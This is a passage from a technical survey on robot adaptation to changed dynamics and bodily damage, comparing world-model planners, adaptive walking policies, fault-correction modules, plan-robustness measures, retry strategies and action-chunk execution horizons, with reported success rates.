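| Cube, in range | 87.3 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 93.9 |
| Cube, out of range | 71.4 | 71.3 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 75.9 |
| Cube, new kinds | 66.4 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| Cube, combinations | 68.4 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 80.4 | 80.3 |

The memory helped in most groups but not all. On Cube, it added nothing within the training range, where the imitation policy did best, and it lowered success under new kinds of change by five points. A reader trained on one family of worlds may misinterpret evidence from outside it. On Reacher, the memory raised success in every group and more than doubled it under new kinds of change. The arm still failed in 60 to 71 percent of episodes in the three groups beyond the training range. With a different JEPA model, success on Reacher reached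 62.3 percent out of range and 65.3 percent under combinations, but only 38.1 percent under new kinds of change.

LeMémoire leads PhysiCalWorld on PushT partly because its training on that task used the true physical parameters of the training worlds, which PhysiCalWorld never receives. A version trained without these parameters scored within 0.7 points of PhysiCalWorld in three of the four groups and 10 points higher under combinations.

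Other experiments confirm that the planner relies on the content of the memory. On PushT with combined changes, success fell from 53.2 to 19.8 percent when the memory was replaced with one from a different world, compared with 40.0 percent when the memory was empty. Most of the benefit came from the first episode. In four worlds with altered commands or a stronger pusher, the typical error in predicting where a push would leave the block fell from 31 pixels with no experience to 12 after one episode and 10 after 150. Filling the memory by exploring beforehand gave about the same success but took an extra seven minutes per world.

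Old memories can hurt an agent's performance when the dynamics change again. Pinon and colleagues switched the world every 25 episodes without telling the agent. With its full memory, the agent succeeded in 56.8 percent of episodes. When it read only its last 50 transitions, it succeeded in 66.3 percent, though it took about nine episodes to recover after each switch. The same model without memory succeeded in 51.0 percent.

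Evidence from real robots is still limited. On recordings of a real arm, a memory from the same scene reduced the wrist camera's prediction error by only 1.3 percent, and nobody has yet used this method to plan on a physical robot.

### What each method needs

None of these methods needs a reward during deployment. They differ mainly in how much the designer has to anticipate. AdaJEPA, JEPA-TTT and the small correction can start from a model of a single world, whereas the methods with fixed weights need a varied training set.

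| Method | Training worlds | Experience before it helps | Computation during deployment | What someone must know about the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaJEPA | One is enough | A few actions in each episode | One gradient step per search | Nothing |
| JEPA-TTT | One is enough | Up to hundreds of episodes | At most one gradient step per search | That it is lasting |
| Small correction | One is enough | Three episodes | 50 gradient steps after each of them | When it begins and ends |
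| PhysiCalWorld | 135, grouped by world | One exploratory clip | One pass through a small network | When to record a new clip |
| *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* | Many, with correct actions | One or more failed attempts | A few gradient steps on one vector | When to start again from the initial vector |
| LeMémoire | 5,200 to 17,489, grouped by world | About one episode | One pass through a small network | When to discard old transitions, unless it reads only recent ones |

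If the delivery robot's likely faults, such as worn wheels and heavy parcels, are easy to simulate, a memory is the better choice because it works within one round and its weights stay fixed. For a fault that nobody simulated, the engineer would have to back up the original weights, update the model, and test it before the robot returns to work.

### Telling a bad reading from a changed world

All of these methods learn from the difference between the predicted and the observed latent state. A faulty sensor also produces such a difference. The agent should trust the reading and correct its model when the floor has become slippery, but it should trust the model and ignore the reading when sunlight briefly dazzles the camera. An agent that updates its weights after every step would learn from the overexposed image as if it showed a real movement.

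Having several sensors makes it easier to tell a faulty sensor from a change in dynamics. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will move 0.5 meters. If the camera measures 0.49 meters and the wheel sensor 2.1, the wheel sensor is more likely to be wrong, and the robot can ignore its reading. If both measure 0.3 meters, the prediction is probably wrong. With a single sensor, the agent can replace a very surprising reading with the prediction for a step or two. This works only for brief faults, because prediction errors build up. After a lasting change, the readings would stay surprising, and an agent that kept rejecting them couldn't adapt.

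When every image is degraded, the agent cannot wait for a clean one, but adapting the encoder can help. AdaJEPA improved planning with blurred, dark or speckled images. Updating only the predictor was less effective, because the error is already in the latent state the predictor receives. The gains were small when Wang and colleagues recolored the block or the target, probably because the model used color to tell them apart. LeMémoire and JEPA-TTT both freeze the encoder, so neither can adapt it to a lasting change in the camera image.

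### When planning itself helps

Planning doesn't protect an agent whose model is wrong. In Suliga and colleagues' simulation, a policy that imitates demonstrations succeeded in 96 percent of runs with the ordinary box, and the planner succeeded in 85 percent. Both success rates fell to zero when the box's weight was shifted.

When both learn from recorded data, whether planning or imitation does better depends on the task. Pinon and colleagues trained PLDM, a planner with a JEPA model, on the same trajectories as the imitation policy GCBC. GCBC did better in seven of the eleven groups measured for both, including all four on Cube, where it led by 10 to 29 points. On Reacher within the training range, PLDM scored 56.4 percent and GCBC less than 3. GCBC used an image encoder pretrained on other data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of planning. Imitation works only if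 the recorded actions are worth copying, but a world model can also learn from aimless ones, such as the random movements used to train JEPA-TTT's model of Reacher.

Li and colleagues tested a version of CQL, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on recorded data, which needed an average of 4.3 to 11.0 attempts, depending on the task. ISE, which plans by generating a video of the task and replans after a failure, needed 2.3 to 7.7. Their own adaptive policy needed only 1.5 to 4.1, so adaptation mattered more than planning in these tasks.

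The clearest advantage of planning is that an agent can use new experience quickly. Zhang and colleagues gave a policy trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the same 500 episodes as JEPA-TTT, along with the true rewards, which their planner never received. The policy reached an average best score of 0.307, compared with the planner's 0.678. A world model can learn what an action did from every transition, successful or not, while a policy trained on rewards learns only from how well the action turned out. Planning is therefore most useful when goals vary, rewards are unavailable during deployment and the agent can tolerate some failures while it corrects its model. Planning also requires time to search. LeMémoire took 0.64 seconds per plan on a fast graphics processor, and each step of Suliga and colleagues' real robot took about 28 seconds, which is acceptable for pushing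 a box but too slow for catching a falling parcel.

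## When the body changes

The delivery robot can drive around a wet floor, but a damaged wheel affects it everywhere. Damage changes the effect of the robot's commands, so "forward" may produce a curve, as it did under the drive-train bias in the person-following tests. Damage may also make some places unreachable, so the robot needs a different plan as well as different movements. Moving the policy to another robot can even change the number of joints or sensors.

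An added load changes how the body responds to each command, but not the joints or their range of motion. Changed proportions, such as longer legs, alter where a foot lands for the same joint angles. Damage removes abilities, often suddenly. A new robot can differ in all these ways, but its manufacturer can usually supply an accurate description of it. Nobody has such a description for a robot that has just broken.

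### A locked joint

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint at a time in a simulated seven-joint arm. The VLA π0.5 completed 96.6 percent of LIBERO tasks with a healthy arm and an average of 48.4 percent with one joint locked. The table gives success rates in percent, with joint 0 at the base and joint 6 at the wrist. It also includes results for joints with greatly increased friction and for a correction module called J-PARC.

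| Faulty joint | Locked | Locked, with J-PARC | High friction | High friction, with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 72.2 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Average | 48.4 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 59.2 |

The damage from losing a joint depends on how much the tasks use it and how far it moves the hand. Joint 1 mainly moves the arm up and down, and no method completed any task without it. Many of those tasks had become physically impossible, so these failures are weak evidence about the policy.

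Jo and colleagues used friction to distinguish poor control from impossible tasks, because a stiff joint can in principle still reach every position. They conclude that the policy fails even when the task remains feasible. But at the friction level in the table, the success rate for six of the seven joints was almost the same as when they were locked. Those joints may hardly have moved in the time available, which would make some tasks impossible in practice.

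Another test gives clearer evidence of a weakness in the policy. The researchers locked a joint for part of a run and then released it. The arm worked normally after the release, but the longer the lock had lasted, the less often π0.5 finished the task. The fault had left the arm in positions from which the policy could not recover.

Training against disturbed commands didn't help. A version of π0.5 retrained with RobustVLA succeeded in 47.5 percent of tasks with a locked joint. A conventional controller didn't help either. Using information about which joint had failed, it moved the other joints to bring the hand as close as possible to each target. But small errors and unusual arm positions accumulated over many steps, so it succeeded in only 46.8 percent of tasks.

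J-PARC leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a correction to the hand's movement. One network detects from recent joint motion whether a joint has failed, and which one. A second network learns the correction from pairs of simulated runs that start identically, one with a healthy arm and one with a locked joint. When the faulty arm strays too far from the healthy arm's path, the training target directs it back. J-PARC was trained only on locked joints, yet it also helped with friction and did no harm when the arm was healthy. *CAPABLE* (2026) likewise adds a correction to an unchanged VLA, but it estimates how much of a commanded motion each joint still carries out. Because this measure is defined the same way for every joint, an estimator trained on failures of one joint can transfer to another.

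### Inferring the body from half a second of motion

The idea of comparing commands with the resulting movement goes back to earlier work on walking robots. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation for a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kilograms and walks without a camera. Training takes place in simulation, in two phases:

1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the current conditions, including the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, and the friction. An encoder compresses them into a code z of eight numbers. A walking policy receives z along with the robot's state, and both networks learn together by trial and error.
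2. An adaptation module learns to estimate z from the last half-second of states and actions. During this phase the robot walks on the module's own estimates, so the training data include the stumbles that wrong estimates cause.

The real robot needs only the adaptation module and the walking policy. The policy issues 100 commands per second, while the module updates z ten times per second.

In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, the method succeeded in 73.5 percent of episodes, compared with 62.4 percent for domain randomization alone. A policy that received the true z reached 76.2 percent, so using an estimate lowered success by only 2.7 percentage points. The real robot carried loads of up to its own weight with a high success rate, though in only five trials per setting. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell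 under loads above 8 kilograms, but it didn't move forward. Motor strength varied by only 10 percent during training, so these results are better evidence of robustness to changes in load and terrain than to serious damage.

A version that estimated the 17 physical numbers instead of the code z succeeded in only 56.5 percent of episodes. Different conditions, such as a weak motor and a heavy load, can produce the same motion, so a module that estimates the physical numbers will often be wrong. The code z only has to capture how the robot should change its walk.

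### Physical estimates or a learned code

Explicit estimates can work when fewer things vary. Li, Ai and colleagues (*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, 2026) studied the Unitree Go2, a 15.7-kilogram four-legged robot, varying its joint ranges and trunk mass. They trained a walking policy that takes a description of the body as input, then a separate module that estimates this description from the last 0.4 seconds of data. They trained the module on 147 million time steps from 36 versions of the body.

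The simulated comparison included five policies:

- The first always received the description of a healthy Go2.
- An oracle received the true description of the changed body.
- Another used the module's estimates of joint limits and mass.
- A fourth used a learned code for the joints instead of physical values.
- The last mapped a short history directly to actions, with no separate estimate.

If R is a policy's average return, its score is the share of the recoverable loss that it recovers:

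(R − R_healthy description) / (R_oracle − R_healthy description)

Unlike a plain success rate, this measure accounts for what the changed body can still do. The explicit estimates and the learned code both came close to the oracle over a wide range of joint limits and loads. The policy without a separate estimate generally did worse than either. Li and colleagues chose the explicit estimates for the real robot because an engineer can inspect them. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials per condition.

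| Change to the real robot | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 0.3 of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Front-right leg limited to 0.1 of its range | 0 | 3 |
| Load of 2.5 kg | 3 | 7 |
| Load of 5 kg | 0 | 5 |

With the leg at 0.3 of its range, the robot used it as a crutch and redistributed its steps among the other legs. Li and colleagues also describe stable walking with "a fully locked leg", but the leg in these trials kept at least a tenth of its range, and at a tenth the adaptive robot still failed seven of ten trials. Ten trials is also a small sample. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02 for the first row and 0.03 for the last, but about 0.2 for the other two.

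### A long memory and many bodies

A policy may be able to estimate a load from half a second of experience, but it usually needs longer to find a new way of walking. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy receives no description of the body. Its network, a transformer with a memory of earlier segments, can use up to about 18 seconds of experience at 50 steps per second.

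The policy also keeps its memory after a fall. During training, it often gets several attempts with the same body and is trained to maximize the total reward across them. An early fall can therefore raise the total if the policy learns something from it that helps in later attempts, much as OpenAI's robot hand learned about its cube during a trial.

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulations of ten commercial and research robots not seen in training, using 1,000 environments for each. The score is the average progress toward a goal, where 1 means reaching it. LocoFormer scored 0.96 without practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained on each robot individually scored 0.99, and a transformer that received each robot's measurements but had a short memory scored 0.78. The gap between LocoFormer and the short-memory transformer was widest on TRON1, a two-legged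 robot without ankles. The short-memory transformer scored 0.07 on it, while LocoFormer scored 0.87 without practice and 0.96 after practice.

The tests on real robots covered more drastic changes:

- When the researchers locked a knee of a walking Go2, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. No three-legged robot had appeared in training.
- A wheeled Go2 changed from rolling to walking when its wheels locked, and went back to rolling when they were released. It also adjusted its gait to an added load.
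- On stilts, a robot took a few unsteady steps before its gait became regular.
- After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to walk with large swings of its thighs.
- A robot on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

These demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible, but not how often a robot would recover, because Liu and colleagues give no success rates. The delay also matters, since two seconds of stumbling is harmless on a laboratory floor but not on a staircase. Training LocoFormer also took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

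### One policy for two, three or four legs

A policy that controls robots with different numbers of joints has to produce a different number of commands for each. LocoFormer handles this with a fixed list of possible joints, and each robot uses the ones it has. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the policy's input from the robot's description file, which lists its parts, masses and joints. Each joint and the part attached to it become one unit of input to a transformer. The units exchange information according to how the body is connected, and each working joint receives its own command.

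Training on many bodies at once is hard to balance because four-legged robots learn quickly and penalties summed over all joints weigh more heavily on robots with more of them. Oh and colleagues therefore divide these penalties by the number of joints or legs. They also draw half of the training robots with a probability proportional to exp(r̄ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is robot i's reward and r̄ is the average over all robots, so the robots that do worst get the most practice. When they sampled all robots equally, the humanoid Atlas didn't learn to walk.

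They then sent two real four-legged robots along a 50-meter outdoor route with slopes, steps and uneven ground. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished without a fall, an emergency stop or human help. The robots completed all 20 runs on four legs and all 20 on three. One robot finished 9 of 10 runs on two legs, and one finished 7 of 10 in a three-legged configuration that was not in the training set. The 95 percent interval for that last result is 40 to 89 percent. The researchers disabled legs by locking their joints, so the robots still carried the legs' weight, whereas most three-legged robots in training were missing the leg entirely.

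On three legs, the robot usually recovered from slips but fell when a swinging foot caught on a branch or a raised edge. On two legs, it fell because it lost its balance and had little chance of regaining it. In simulation, the policy followed speed commands well on a 70-kilogram robot, although the heaviest four-legged robot in training weighed 52 kilograms. It followed them less precisely on a 2.5-kilogram robot, which weighed less than a quarter as much as the lightest in training.

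PolyMorph depends on an accurate description file. If a joint seizes during a walk, the file is wrong until someone corrects it. LocoFormer always works out the body from experience, so it is better suited to unexpected changes, while PolyMorph is better suited to planned changes of hardware.

### Separating the robot from the world

A new arm causes a further problem for a planner that predicts camera images, because the arm appears in those images. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this misleads the planner. The world model was not trained on images of the new arm, so its predictions are poor. The planner also compares predicted images with a goal image, and the arm can take up so many pixels that matching its position counts for more than moving the object.

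Their remedy, robot-aware control, splits the prediction in two. Let r be the robot's joint positions, w the image with the robot blacked out, and a the action. Then

P(r′, w′ | r, w, a) = P_robot(r′ | r, a) × P_world(w′ | w, r, r′, a)

The first factor predicts how the arm moves, and engineers can often calculate it from the manufacturer's specifications. The second predicts what happens to the objects, and the robot learns it from data. For a new arm, engineers replace the first factor and keep the second. The planner's score also has separate terms for the robot and the objects, so the goal image doesn't need to contain a robot.

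*Know Thyself* transferred a planner from a small five-joint arm to a seven-joint Franka arm without any new training. The Franka pushed objects to their targets in 22 of 30 trials, while an ordinary image-predicting planner failed in all 30. Neither the split model nor the separated score worked as well alone. The split model with the ordinary score failed every time, often because the planner pulled the arm out of view to match a goal image that showed no robot. The separated score with the ordinary model succeeded in 6 trials. Training on several robots raised the full method to 27 successes and the ordinary planner to 11. Picking up and placing a block was harder. The method succeeded in 8 of 20 simulated trials on a new arm, though its success rate on the original arm was only 55 percent.

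Later methods apply a similar idea to policies that don't plan. *Mirage* (2024) edits the camera image to compensate for the visual difference between the old robot and the new one, and *SHADOW* (2025) uses masks of the robot to transfer a policy to other single-arm robots. Robot-aware control needs a correct model of the arm, so it doesn't by itself handle a hidden fault. But because it models the robot separately, an engineer has to correct only P_robot if a motor weakens, and everything the planner has learned about objects remains valid.

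### Learning what each action does

Most policies learn a fixed meaning for each command, such as "turn 30 degrees to the right". Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*, designed a policy for indoor navigation that starts each episode with no information about what its movement commands do. Their Action Adaptive Policy compares the camera images and position readings from before and after each command, and stores a summary of the command's effect. The part of the network that chooses the next command receives these summaries but not the commands' names or order, so it has to choose commands by their effects.

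In training, turns were off by at most 15 degrees and moves by at most 5 centimeters. In testing, the errors went up to 180 degrees and 40 centimeters. The policy's success rate stayed about the same for all rotation errors, because a command that turns the robot 120 degrees instead of 30 is still useful once its effect is known. Performance declined only for very large errors in distance.

The most severe test disabled all turns in one direction except the half-turn. When the goal was given as coordinates, the Action Adaptive Policy succeeded in 96 to 98 percent of episodes. None of the other methods, which included a version of Rapid Motor Adaptation, reached 30 percent. The robots in RobustNav had succeeded in about 21 percent of episodes under a similar fault, but they could turn only 30 degrees at a time. Zeng and colleagues' robot could replace a missing 30-degree turn with a half-turn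 and a 150-degree turn the other way.

The policy did not immediately learn to avoid disabled commands, and in more than 80 percent of episodes it tried at least one of them more than once. It used disabled commands 16 to 28 times per episode on average, compared with more than 80 times for the other methods. When a real robot with altered movements searched for an apple or a chair, the policy succeeded in 65 percent of 20 episodes, while an ordinary policy trained with the same small errors succeeded in 30 percent.

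### A softer body

Engineers can also change the body so that errors matter less. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, trained a gripper policy in simulation with a rigid body. Only the real robot had a compliant gripper, which gives way under pressure. When the table was 6 millimeters higher than expected, the compliant gripper lifted the object in 63.3 percent of trials and the rigid one in 36.7 percent. Safety stops fell from 53.3 to 16.7 percent.

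The reason is that the contact force is roughly the gripper's stiffness times the distance it is pushed back. At a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimeter, a 6-millimeter error produces 300 newtons, enough to trigger a stop or cause damage. At 2 newtons per millimeter, the same error produces only 12 newtons. The softer gripper corrects for the error on contact, before any network could have inferred the height of the table.

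A robot with a soft torso gives similar but weaker evidence. In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025), it lifted objects in 94.1 percent of simulated trials and 88 percent of real ones without domain randomization or other transfer methods. The project attributes this partly to the soft body, but these figures include no rigid robot for comparison. Compliance reduces the harm from small position errors but can't restore a lost joint.

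### Robust walking and robust planning

A robot that walks well after damage may still plan badly. Suppose the delivery robot's controller learns to compensate for a weak motor on level floors. Every trip down the hall succeeds, so the planner gets no evidence that its estimates are wrong until it sends the robot up the ramp to the annex. Its estimates need to reflect which routes the robot can still complete and how long they now take. The three-legged robots in PolyMorph's tests, for example, should avoid raised edges where possible, but the walking policy only follows speed commands and doesn't choose the route.

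In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) tested this directly with simulated Go2 robots and H1 humanoids. They weakened up to three joints, added loads and reduced foot grip, but left the walking policies unchanged. For each mission, the planner could choose a direct route over three hazards, a mixed route over one, or a long detour over easy ground, or it could refuse the mission.

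They compared planners that received different information. One learned a decision policy, which scores each route by how likely a fully informed planner is to choose it. Another learned to predict whether the robot could complete each route and how long it would take. A third, which they call a capability contract, predicted the chance of success on each type of terrain and multiplied these probabilities along the route.

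In their illustration, a damaged robot has a 0.71 chance of success on stairs, 0.85 on boxes, 0.68 on rough ground and 0.995 on each gentle slope. The chance of completing the direct route is therefore 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.68 = 0.41, compared with 0.84 for the mixed route and 0.97 for the detour. If the mission requires at least 0.7, the planner can take the mixed route. If people are nearby and the mission requires 0.9, the planner switches to the detour. The decision policy, however, gives the mixed route a preference of only 0.62. If the operator requires more confidence than that, the robot refuses the mission even though a safe route exists.

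Iqbal and Kumar set each planner so that, in at most 5 percent of missions on average, it would choose a route the robot couldn't reliably complete. On the Go2, the decision policy refused about 32 percent of missions, while the two planners that predicted outcomes refused 7 to 8 percent. On the H1, the decision policy refused 57 percent and the other two refused 35 or 36 percent. Penalizing the decision policy during training for choosing impossible routes removed much of the difference, but the best penalty depended on the permitted risk. A policy that takes the permitted risk as an input might also learn to switch routes, but Iqbal and Kumar didn't test one.

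The robot also has to learn its new limits without falling on every hazard. In the tests, it took two walks over easier terrain and recorded its speed, tilt, energy use and how often its motors reached their limits. A model trained on 200 other damaged robots then predicted from these records how well it would do on the hazards. For a random pair of hazards, one that the Go2 could cross and one that it couldn't, the model ranked the crossable one higher 87 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when using the average over all robots. Trying every hazard four times gave similar accuracy but caused 16 to 18 falls per robot, compared with fewer than 0.1 for the two easy walks.

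This is good evidence that a planner benefits from explicit predictions of what a damaged body can do, but it comes only from simulation. The researchers also combined results recorded separately for each terrain and never had a robot walk a complete route, so the tests leave out effects that build up along the way, such as an overheating motor. The walking policies didn't adapt, so the robot's abilities stayed constant after the damage. With a controller like LocoFormer, those abilities could improve within seconds, and the planner would refuse routes the robot could now complete unless it repeated its test walks.

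## Making multi-step plans reliable

Iqbal and Kumar's capability contract estimates a route's chance of success by multiplying the chances for each type of terrain. This is correct only if the causes of failure are independent. A slip on a wet tile may be random, but a weak motor affects every ramp on the route. A plan's reliability and whether retrying helps both depend on which kind of cause is involved.

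### Three measures of a plan's robustness

A symbolic planner describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. Engineers often don't know all of them. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the engineer mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible and give each a probability. With K such unknowns there are 2^K complete models, and one of them is the real one. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the models in which it works:

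R(π) = Σ P(D), over all models D in which π reaches the goal

Their worked example is abstract, but it fits a robot that needs an elevator. The robot plans to call the elevator by radio and then press the button. The radio call may require a permission the robot lacks, and the button may be disconnected. If each problem has a probability of one half, the plan fails only when both occur, so R = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the engineer thinks the call requires permission with probability 0.9, R falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. This assumes the robot still presses the button after a refused call. If it stopped at the first refusal, R would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

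*Life, uh, Finds a Way* (Baranski and Tani, 2024) measures how much imprecision a plan tolerates. It treats a plan as a sequence of waypoints that a controller visits in order. The plan's ε-tube contains every plan whose waypoints lie within a distance ε of the original waypoints, and its ε-reliability is the share of these nearby plans that succeed. A plan is robust if this share is 1 for some ε above zero. Suppose the delivery robot passes through a doorway with 10 centimeters to spare on each side, and only its sideways position matters. The plan is robust because every shift of up to 10 centimeters succeeds. For ε = 20 centimeters, the reliability is 0.5, and with two such doorways it is 0.25. The ε-reliability is useful only if ε matches the robot's real positioning error.

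A third approach accounts for the spread of results. *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pimentel and Brem, 1994) describes a planner that scales the value V of each final state to lie between 0 and 1, then maximizes the expected value of V^(1−R), where R is a robustness factor that the user chooses. At R = 0, the planner maximizes the average value. At R = 0.5, it values a guaranteed 0.25 as much as an even chance of 1 or 0, and at R = 0.6 the equivalent guaranteed value falls to about 0.18. Raising R therefore makes the planner more cautious than one that maximizes the average, without making it consider only the worst case.

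One test used a simulated arm that has six actions to stack numbered blocks. Each block scores its number times its height, and each attempt to pick up or stack a block succeeds 72 percent of the time. With R = 0.5, the arm first raises a stack with the least valuable block so that the most valuable one can go on top. This scores 51 if all six actions succeed, but 13 if only the first three do. With R = 0.6, the arm immediately puts the most valuable block on a lower stack, which limits the score to 43 but secures at least 23 after two successful actions. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the R = 0.6 plan averaged 31.50 with a standard deviation of 6.82, compared with 32.06 and 9.67 for the R = 0.5 plan. A score of 23 is not guaranteed, because an arm that keeps trying has about a 93 percent chance of placing the valuable block within six actions.

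### Compounding failures and retries

Small failure rates add up over a long plan. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98 percent of the time and failures are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds only 36 percent of the time.

Allowing one retry per step makes a long plan much more reliable if the second attempt is independent of the first. A step with a success rate of 0.95 then fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. A 20-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95 percent, compared with 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, without retries.

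If a lasting change caused the first failure, the retry fails too. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a gripper that fails every time it tries to lift a heavy ball if it has an internal fault, and succeeds every time otherwise. The table shows how much the cause of failure matters for a 20-step plan when each step, measured over many robots, succeeds 95 percent of the time.

| Cause of the failures | No retries | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
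|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, independent at each attempt | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| Chance in four-fifths of cases, a lasting fault at that step in the rest | 36% | 79% | 82% |
| A separate lasting fault at each step | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| One lasting fault that blocks every step | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last row shows that multiplying per-step success rates can also underestimate a plan's reliability. If 5 percent of robots have a broken motor that stops them immediately and the others never fail, the plan succeeds 95 percent of the time, however long it is. To predict a plan's reliability from per-step success rates, a tester therefore also needs to know how failures are related.

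The robot can use its own failures to decide when to stop retrying. In the second row of the table, a lasting fault accounts for 20 percent of first failures. After two failures in a row at the same step, the probability of a lasting fault rises to 86 percent, so the robot should try something else. Baranski and Tani study the extreme case of a world without randomness, where a failed part of a plan will always fail again. Their agent avoids every plan that contains the failed part, and for a while it also avoids plans with similar parts.

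For a retry to work, the robot must also notice the failure and be able to undo it. If the robot notices only four in five failures, one retry per step raises the reliability of the 20-step plan to 79 percent instead of 95 percent. If the first attempt sends the parcel down the stairs and the robot can't retrieve it, a retry doesn't help.

Retries can replace robustness to brief, independent disturbances, such as a shove or a slipped grasp, as long as the robot notices the failure, can undo it and has time to try again. Each action can then be less precise. Retrying the same action is not enough when the change lasts, as with a worn motor, a displaced camera or a floor that stays slippery. The next attempt then has to be different, for instance by taking another route, using another action that has the same effect, or planning with a corrected model.

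### How long to commit to a plan

Many robot policies predict a chunk of future actions and execute part of it before they use a new camera image, so the robot cannot notice a failure until then. The prediction horizon is the number of actions in the chunk, and the execution horizon is the number the robot executes before using a new image. Policies that imitate demonstrations often do better when they execute half a second to a second of actions before using a new image. Model-predictive control works best with a new image after every action, which should also allow the fastest corrections.

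*VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) models the choice of execution horizon, the number of actions executed from a chunk before switching to the next, as a trade-off. A longer horizon means fewer switches, each of which risks an inconsistent movement, but it gives errors in the policy's implicit model of the dynamics more time to grow. In the paper's model, performance peaks at one horizon and falls on either side of it.

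Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that executing a long chunk of actions without new observations helps mainly because the policy has a short memory. For example, a human demonstrator might pause for a second before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two images can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may keep waiting. If it commits to a chunk that includes the end of the pause, it goes on to insert the part. The researchers trained policies with a two-image memory on four simulated tasks, using either demonstrators that relied on the past or automated ones that responded only to the present state. With the second kind, policies generally did best when they took a new observation after every action, and success declined as they executed more actions between observations.

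Committing to several actions before looking again is usually said to help because fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. On a furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues reduced compounding errors by collecting corrections in the situations that the policy itself reached, but this changed the best commitment length much less than changing the demonstrator did. They mention an earlier experiment in which long commitments still helped with a demonstrator that used only the present state, and suggest that the experiment had too little training data or a demonstrator that failed too often. When they gave policies a long enough memory, looking after every action worked best, so a designer who can lengthen the memory doesn't have to give up fast reactions.

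Fast reactions matter most when objects move. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the VLA π0.5 on two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks, including picking a cube from a conveyor belt. The best prediction horizon was about one second on both simulated benchmarks. On the conveyor, an early training checkpoint did best when it executed 5 actions before predicting again, while a later one did best with 15. The later checkpoint barely moved at the start of each chunk, so with a shorter execution horizon, the scene had hardly changed by the next prediction and the policy kept repeating the same slow start.

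Computing time also affects the choice. If the robot stands still while it computes the next chunk, a shorter commitment means more waiting, and the cube keeps moving during each wait. With 10 actions per chunk, policies that paused to compute succeeded in 20 percent of conveyor trials, while those that computed while moving succeeded in 60 to 75 percent. The chunks also have to join smoothly. ABPolicy, the best method on the conveyor, was designed for smooth transitions, and a method that mainly delivered actions sooner did no better than a slower one that kept the movement continuous. When the action rate was raised from 20 to 30 per second, ABPolicy's success on the fast belt rose from 13 to 93 percent. These figures come from only 15 trials each, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

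A robot could also vary how many actions it carries out before looking again. Li and colleagues tested a method that has the robot look sooner when its predicted actions are uncertain, and it never beat the best fixed horizon. The predictions can be uncertain just because several actions are equally good, and they can be confident right before an object moves away. Measuring the uncertainty also takes extra computing time. *PACE* (2026) instead ends each run of actions where the predicted movement slows down, and reports gains in simulation and on real robots. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) trains a separate module by trial and error to choose the number of actions, based on the current observation and the predicted chunk.

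For now, the engineer should choose the commitment length by testing several values with the real computing delay, and repeat the test after retraining the policy.

### When luck looks like control

Some planners learn by imitating the recorded runs that turned out well. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. During deployment, an engineer specifies a high return, and the policy picks actions that preceded such returns in the data. This works when the same actions always have the same result, but when results vary by chance, a high return may have been luck. If a robot sometimes crosses a wet lobby at full speed without slipping, those runs will be among its fastest deliveries, and a policy set to aim for fast deliveries will imitate them.

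Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the problem with three actions that the recorded agent chose equally often. One always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5, and the third is a gamble that never earns exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, the share that gambled is

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time, and its average return is (1/3)(−2.5) + (2/3)(1) = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of one-third more precise.

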